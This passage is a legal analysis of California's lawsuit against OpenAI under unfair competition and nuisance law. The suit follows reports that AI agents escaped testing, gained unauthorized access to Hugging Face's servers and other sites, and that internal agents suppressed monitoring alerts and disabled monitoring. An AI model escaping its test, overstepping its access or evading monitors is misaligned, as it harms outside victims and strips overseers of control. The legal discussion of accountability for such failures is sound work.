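The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, which the plaintiff is said to "borrow", and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even unintentionally. Bonta's office reads the statute generously, and stressed the legislature's "broad, sweeping language" in a 2025 advisory about AI, which Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) summarises.

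Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's public statements. The California Attorney General alleges that the company assured the public that it kept experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it was breaking its own policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the most specific charge, that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. This is a shrewd way to bring the case because the court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, without deciding who accessed Hugging Face's servers or what anyone intended.

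The state also relies on OpenAI's disclosures since July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites the company's October report that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

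California also complains that OpenAI has obstructed its investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and says it received little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state accuses the company of withholding details of the full set of incidents. If that is true, the state doesn't know what most of the more than 80 losses of control were, so the court can learn very little from that figure.

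The complaint says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, its own staff discovered it and called Hugging Face. The state may mean that Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly before OpenAI did, which is true. The discrepancy won't matter much to a claim about poor monitoring, because OpenAI took about a week to notice on either account.

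California does not sue directly under a hacking statute. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public bodies to abate nuisances. The state could rely on § 502 to show that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, and it alleges that the agents gained "unauthorized access" to other organisations' databases. But neither Johnson nor Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, mentions a hacking statute among the state's allegations. Relying on one would be risky, because the state would then have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The state can avoid having to prove this by arguing that the practices were deceptive or unfair.

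The nuisance claim is less conventional. A public nuisance is something that interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people at once, such as fumes from a factory. A California appeals court stretched the idea in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), when it held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI developed its models "knowingly" without adequate safeguards.

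The lead paint was still on the walls, but OpenAI's agents left Hugging Face's servers in July, so the state has to show that the nuisance is OpenAI's continuing testing. It points to similar attacks that have come to light since, and argues that a future escape could endanger anything connected to the internet. OpenAI can answer that it has strengthened its safeguards and that a risk of future harm to unknown people is too vague to be a nuisance. Some courts would sympathise with OpenAI. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it found that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product.

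### What California wants, and how OpenAI has replied

Bonta is asking for an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, and the profits OpenAI made from the practices in question. Smalley adds that the state wants money returned to the people and organisations that lost it. Each defendant also faces civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. The two defendants would together owe $400,000 if each of the 80 losses of control counts as one, or about $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered does.

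In deception cases, California courts have also counted each misleading communication or each person misled as a separate violation. An appeals court used this approach in 2022 when it upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Because OpenAI has so many users, the claim about misleading safety promises could cost it the most.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said that since July the company had, among other steps, published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

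OpenAI's reply is a weak legal defence, even though Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into outside systems and a ruling against OpenAI alone would leave other developers' tests unchanged. A state doesn't have to sue every offender at once, and a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm, the owners pointed out that few tugs carried radios to receive weather reports. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because a trade may have been too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The reply may even help OpenAI's opponents, since it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every major lab has identified it.

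By early December, no court response from OpenAI and no ruling had become public. The state's latest statement was Bonta's newsletter of 22 November, which accused OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### If Hugging Face does not sue

Hugging Face is not among the plaintiffs. It has treated OpenAI as a partner since July, and Delangue's remark that OpenAI meant no harm suggests that it is unlikely to sue. It may value the relationship more than recovering the cost of the clean-up.

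Without Hugging Face as a plaintiff, it is harder to get a court to settle the law. Hugging Face has the best evidence, the clearest losses and an undoubted right to sue under both hacking statutes, and nobody else can claim its losses. The hacking claims therefore depend on plaintiffs such as LASST, who must first show that they have a right to sue.

Even if Hugging Face doesn't sue, its users can sue OpenAI if the agents' access to their data caused them a loss, though some might prefer to sue Hugging Face for failing to keep the agents out. The California Attorney General doesn't need a victim's consent to sue either. The complaint in an unrelated case, *People v. Hyundai*, sets out the attorney general's power to seek injunctions and penalties for unfair competition in the name of the People. A court could compel Hugging Face's staff to give evidence in such a case.

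Hugging Face could also decide later to sue. Unless it has signed a binding release, its friendly statements don't end its claims. Under § 1030(g), it has two years to sue from the intrusion or from discovering the damage, which gives it until July 2028. OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it until then.

### What a judgment can do that a conviction can't

For an individual, a criminal conviction is a heavier sanction than losing a civil case because it can lead to prison. For a company the difference is less obvious, because California's civil penalties could be far higher than the federal criminal fines. The standard maximum fine for an organisation is $500,000 for a federal felony and $200,000 for the kind of misdemeanour that a first offence of obtaining information would normally be, though a court can go up to twice the gain or loss.

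Both civil and criminal courts can order a company to compensate victims and can control its future conduct. A federal judge must usually order a company convicted of a property crime to repay the victims. A civil court can order OpenAI to monitor its agents or keep them off the internet, and a criminal court can impose similar conditions by putting a company on probation.

Civil law's important advantage is that it covers carelessness, which is probably what went wrong when an agent breaks out of a test. If developers have to pay when a badly supervised test harms someone, they have a reason to supervise their tests. But civil law has no good equivalent of public condemnation. A rich company can treat damages as a cost of doing business, and it can settle without admitting anything, so the next victim learns little about the facts or the law.

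A civil case can also help a criminal one. If *People v. OpenAI* goes ahead, the state will be able to demand internal messages and question OpenAI's staff under oath, although individuals can refuse to incriminate themselves. The most interesting documents would be those from the days before OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. If they showed that a manager knew agents were getting into outside systems and wanted them to continue, a prosecutor would have the guilty employee missing so far, and the civil suit would not prevent a charge.
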